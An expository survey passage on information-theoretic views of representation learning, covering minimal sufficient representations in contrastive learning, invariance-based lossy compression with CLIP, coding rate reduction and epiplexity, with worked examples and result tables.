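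Without redundancy, compression can destroy label information. In *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) state that a minimal representation T, which holds only what the views share, so that I(X₁;T|X₂) = 0, loses exactly I(X₁;Y|X₂) of the label information. Such a T adds nothing about Y once X₂ is known, so the inequality in step 2 becomes an equality. Step 1 becomes an equality if X₂ reveals nothing about Y beyond what X₁ does, but the theorem as stated omits this condition. Without it, the formula can fail. If the two views are independent fair bits and Y records whether they differ, the formula gives a loss of 1 bit, although neither view alone contains any information about Y.

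Wang and colleagues give the example of a video and its soundtrack. Suppose the video shows which of two people is present and whether that person is on the left or the right, while the soundtrack reveals only who it is. The two share one bit of information, the person's identity. A minimal representation of the video identifies the person perfectly but omits their position, so it is useless for tracking.

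If only one view exists, a designer can make two by altering each input at random, for example by shifting an image slightly. The views are mutually redundant if the alterations preserve all label information. An encoder trained on shifted images discards fine details of position. The method matches the supervised bottleneck if the two views share only the label, and it cannot safely discard anything if they are identical.

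To train networks, Federici and colleagues encode both views and minimise

−I(T₁;T₂) + β × (average divergence between p(t|x₁) and p(t|x₂))

where β multiplies the compression term and the average covers both orders of the KL divergence. The first term makes the two representations informative about each other, and the second makes the encoders treat the two views alike. On handwritten digits with small distortions and corrupted pixels, the network with β = 1 kept almost nothing but label information. A classifier trained on its output needed only one labelled example per digit to come close to its full accuracy.

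Results were less clear on MIR-Flickr, a collection of user-tagged photographs, where the task was to assign the photographs to 38 topics. A larger β greatly improved performance when the classifier had few labelled examples, but slightly reduced it when all the labels were available. Federici and colleagues attribute the reduction to imperfect redundancy, since tags may not mention everything relevant to a topic. Their best-known result, on matching sketches to photographs, is weaker evidence for learning without labels, because they used class labels to pair sketches with photographs for training.

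Wang and colleagues tested whether adding information would help on new tasks. They started with SimCLR, a contrastive method, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image among versions of other images. They then added a second objective, reconstructing the input from the representation. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, they froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to several datasets:

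| Images classified | SimCLR accuracy | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 29.5% | 33.7% |
| Flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| Traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% |

Reconstruction made no difference on the original dataset but helped on the others. The gains were smaller after training on ImageNet, where accuracy on flowers rose from 93.5% to 94.5%. Putting too much weight on the extra information lowered accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise.

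These results show that features useful for reconstruction can help on new tasks, but not that SimCLR's representations were already minimal. Wang and colleagues argue that the representations were nearly minimal, because adding penalties to remove unshared information barely changed accuracy. However, they chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would favour strengths that did not reduce accuracy, and they did not measure how much information the penalties removed. Federici and colleagues point out that an objective that only rewards shared information does nothing to make a network discard the rest.

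### Changes that should not matter

A designer can specify which changes to an input should not affect any relevant label, instead of choosing a second view. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) derives the rate needed to perform well simultaneously on all tasks whose labels are unaffected by those changes. The compressed code only has to support good predictions, so the image reconstructed from it need not be accurate or realistic.

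Suppose the permitted changes sort the inputs into groups, and let M(X) name the group that contains X. If the changes are rotations of a point around the origin, M is the point's distance from the origin. A task is invariant if p(y|x) is the same for every input in a group. The label then depends on X only through M, so the extra logarithmic loss from predicting with T instead of X is

H(Y|T) − H(Y|X) = I(M;Y|T) ≤ H(M|T)

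The task of naming the group, Y = M, reaches this upper limit. A code that does well on this one task therefore does at least as well on every other invariant task, and nobody has to list them. Since M is an exact function of X, the information curve is the straight line described in the previous section. The lowest rate is

H(M) − δ, for δ up to H(M)

where δ is the largest extra loss allowed on any task. Each bit of extra loss saves exactly one bit of rate.

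The saving can be very large. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes 1,000 bits, but if no task depends on their order, M is the number of heads, which has an entropy of about 6 bits. The theorem's guarantee does not cover later questions about order, such as how the first flip landed.

For images, the groups are usually too complicated to write down, so Dubois and colleagues train networks on altered inputs. One method reconstructs the original image from the code for an altered copy. The other is contrastive, like SimCLR, and adds a penalty on code length. In a test on handwritten digits, they treated any two images with the same label as versions of each other. The theoretical minimum was log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the two methods needed 5.7 and 5.9 bits.

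Their largest test used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP learns to match each image to its caption, so the permitted change is roughly to replace an image by another that fits the same description. Dubois and colleagues froze CLIP, trained a compressor for its output, and applied that compressor unchanged to eight other datasets. The table shows four of them:

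| Dataset | JPEG, bits per image | Compressed CLIP, bits per image | Accuracy with uncompressed CLIP | Accuracy with compressed CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| Car models | 192,000 | 1,470 | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Tissue samples | 96,000 | 1,490 | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.3% | 95.2% |

On ImageNet, the code used about 1/1,100 as many bits as JPEG, and accuracy matched the 76.1% achieved by a strong model trained on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the saving was only sevenfold. The compressed codes were similar in length across datasets, so the size of the saving mostly reflects the size of the original files. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so sending only the label would take at most 10 bits, but that code would not help with the other datasets.

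Dubois and colleagues also report that no two images with different labels received the same code, and infer that the codes retained all the label information. This is weak evidence because a code of more than 1,000 bits can give every image in a dataset its own value. Collisions would therefore be rare even if the code kept little that a classifier could use for new images.

The 3.6-point drop on tissue samples shows that a compressor built for one family of tasks can hurt performance on a task outside it. Dubois and colleagues warn that a code based on captions may make it impossible to outline the objects in an image, because a caption rarely gives their exact shapes. They suggest keeping one copy of the original data in case the tasks change.

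The choice of permitted changes also affects which tasks a network does well on. Unlike CLIP, SimCLR treats crops, flips and similar edits of an image as equivalent. After compression, a smaller version of CLIP was far better than SimCLR at identifying car models, with 68.0% accuracy against 29.6%, but worse on CIFAR-10, with 65.5% against 78.6%. The two networks also had different training data, so the permitted changes may not explain the whole difference.

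### The volume of the representations

In *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020), Yu, Chan and colleagues define a good representation by its geometry. Their principle, maximal coding rate reduction, is to spread the whole dataset over as large a volume as possible while confining each class to a small one. They measure volume with a rate–distortion formula, so they don't have to estimate mutual information between continuous variables.

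Suppose each representation t is a vector of d numbers, and a code may describe it with a total squared error of ε². Let C be the average over the dataset of the matrix ttᵀ, whose entries are the products of pairs of components. The estimated rate is

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²) C)

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. Each eigenvalue λᵢ of C contributes ½ log₂(1 + dλᵢ/ε²) bits. This is close to the earlier Gaussian formula, ½ log₂(σ²/D), with an allowed error of D = ε²/d per component. The added 1 keeps the contribution from becoming negative when the variance is below the allowed error.

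If the data fall into groups, let πⱼ be the fraction of the data in group j, and let Cⱼ be the average of ttᵀ within that group. Coding each group separately takes an average of

R_groups = Σ πⱼ × ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²) Cⱼ)

bits per input. Training maximises the difference, ΔR = R − R_groups. The representations must have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could increase ΔR by making every vector longer.

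For example, suppose there are two equally common classes, the representations are vectors of length 1 in four dimensions, and ε² is 0.1:

| Arrangement | R, bits | R_groups, bits | ΔR, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes spread evenly over all four dimensions | 6.92 | 6.92 | 0 |
| Each class on its own line, at right angles | 4.39 | 2.68 | 1.71 |
| Each class spread over its own plane, at right angles | 6.92 | 4.39 | 2.53 |

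The last two arrangements both identify the class perfectly. The information bottleneck would penalise the variation within each class as superfluous, while coding rate reduction rewards it as long as the classes stay in separate directions. The variation could be useful for a later task. Yu and colleagues also report that coding rate reduction was much more robust to wrong training labels than ordinary cross-entropy training.

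The example also shows that ΔR does not estimate the information about the class. With two classes, that information cannot exceed 1 bit, but ΔR is 2.53 bits. The formula for R treats the whole dataset as a single Gaussian cloud, and coding the vectors that way takes more bits than specifying which plane each vector is in and where it lies on that plane. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book that restates the principle, notes that analysing each subspace separately gives a more accurate rate.

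The definition of ΔR depends on knowing the groups, which are the classes when the data have labels. If all the data form one group, R and R_groups are equal, and ΔR is zero for every representation. Without labels, Yu and colleagues optimise the groups together with the network, letting each input belong to several groups with different probabilities.

However, the objective alone cannot determine which grouping is meaningful. In the four-symbol example, a sufficiently flexible network could put {1,3} and {2,4} on separate planes, or {1,2} and {3,4}. Both can have the same ΔR, but only the first keeps information about the original label. Something else has to favour one grouping, such as limits on the network or a rule that altered copies of the same image belong together. Such a rule again requires someone to choose which alterations should not matter.

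### Structure that a limited learner can find

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset, without choosing a target. Its motivation is a puzzle about the data processing inequality, which implies that running a fixed program on existing data adds no information. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned superhuman chess from little more than the rules, and its network stores megabytes of what it learned.

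Let X now stand for the whole dataset. A program P assigns a probability to every possible dataset and must do so within a fixed amount of computation. To send the data, someone can first send the program and then use its probabilities to encode the data. The best program within the limit, P*, is the one that minimises the expected total length:

length of P + average of log₂ (1/P(X))

The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*. The second part, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which counts the bits that still look random to this learner. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest of them.

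A sequence of n fair coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probabilities to all sequences. Its time-bounded entropy is about n bits. The output of a pseudorandom generator scores nearly the same on both measures, although the generator only expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 100 bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 100 bits, but to a learner with limited computation the output appears to contain nearly n bits of randomness. A simple repeating pattern scores low on both measures. Data have high epiplexity only if a long program predicts them so much better than any short one that the bits saved in encoding the data exceed the program's extra length.

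Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits it would take to reproduce a trained one. They offer two methods:

1. The prequential estimate is essentially the regret that Yang and colleagues used to predict the generalisation gap. If the losses on five successive tokens, each measured before training on that token, are 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and 4.5 bits, and the final network has a loss of 4.5 bits on each, the estimate is 3.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.5 bits.
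2. The requential estimate trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network. At each step, the code needs roughly D(teacher‖student) bits to specify the next training example, and the total is the length of a code for the student.

Both methods vary the size of the network and the amount of training to find the shortest total code within the compute limit. The prequential estimate needs only an ordinary training curve, but it relies on a heuristic and doesn't correspond to an explicit code for the network. The requential estimate does correspond to an explicit code, but it usually takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, though the two often rank datasets similarly.

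Yang and colleagues compared networks on the same labels and treated a small regret as a good sign. Finzi and colleagues instead compare datasets, looking for data from which a network learns more.

One of their experiments used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule:

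| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The difference in epiplexity therefore comes from what the models could learn with limited computation, not from the length of the rule.

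More computation can also reduce epiplexity. In a related experiment with rule 54, some models worked through the intermediate rows instead of predicting the final one directly. Above a certain compute budget, these models suddenly did better and their epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule step by step. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes a similar effect in simulated markets, where the epiplexity of the prices can collapse if a learner receives the simulator's code.

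An older measure of structure, the Kolmogorov structure function, has no compute limit. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, analyse it for a single string x. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops, and K(A) is the same for a program that lists a set A of strings. The structure function is

h(α) = min log₂ |A|, over all sets A that contain x and have K(A) ≤ α

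where |A| is the number of strings in A. The limit α is the number of bits allowed for describing the set, and h(α) is the number then needed to pick out x. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the limit on a model's complexity plays the role that the rate plays in Shannon's theory.

For example, suppose x has 1,000 bits, of which 100 are ones in random places. The set of all 1,000-bit strings has a very short description but leaves 1,000 bits to specify. The set of strings with exactly 100 ones takes only a few more bits to describe and leaves about 464 to specify. Describing any smaller set that contains x would take at least as many extra bits as it saved, apart from a small constant. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the smallest sufficient model the minimal sufficient statistic. Its description contains the meaningful information in x, and the other 464 bits are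 noise.

Both measures separate structure from noise without a label, but they can disagree about the same data. A program of a few bits can compute the final row of the cellular automata from the first under any of the three rules, so none of them has much structure if the program has no time limit. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, whereas a training run gives at least a rough estimate of epiplexity.

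The important question for learning is whether data with more epiplexity prepare a model better for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small photographs, using models with up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and photographs the lowest, although the photographs contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random, such as exact pixel values. The ranking fits the observation that training on text tends to transfer more broadly than training on images, but a comparison of three kinds of data cannot show that epiplexity is the reason.

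A more controlled test used the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out how the game could have reached it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models that had seen the position first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

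Finzi and colleagues warn that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model learns, not what that structure is. A model trained on rule 54 could learn a lot about cellular automata without learning anything that helps it transcribe speech.
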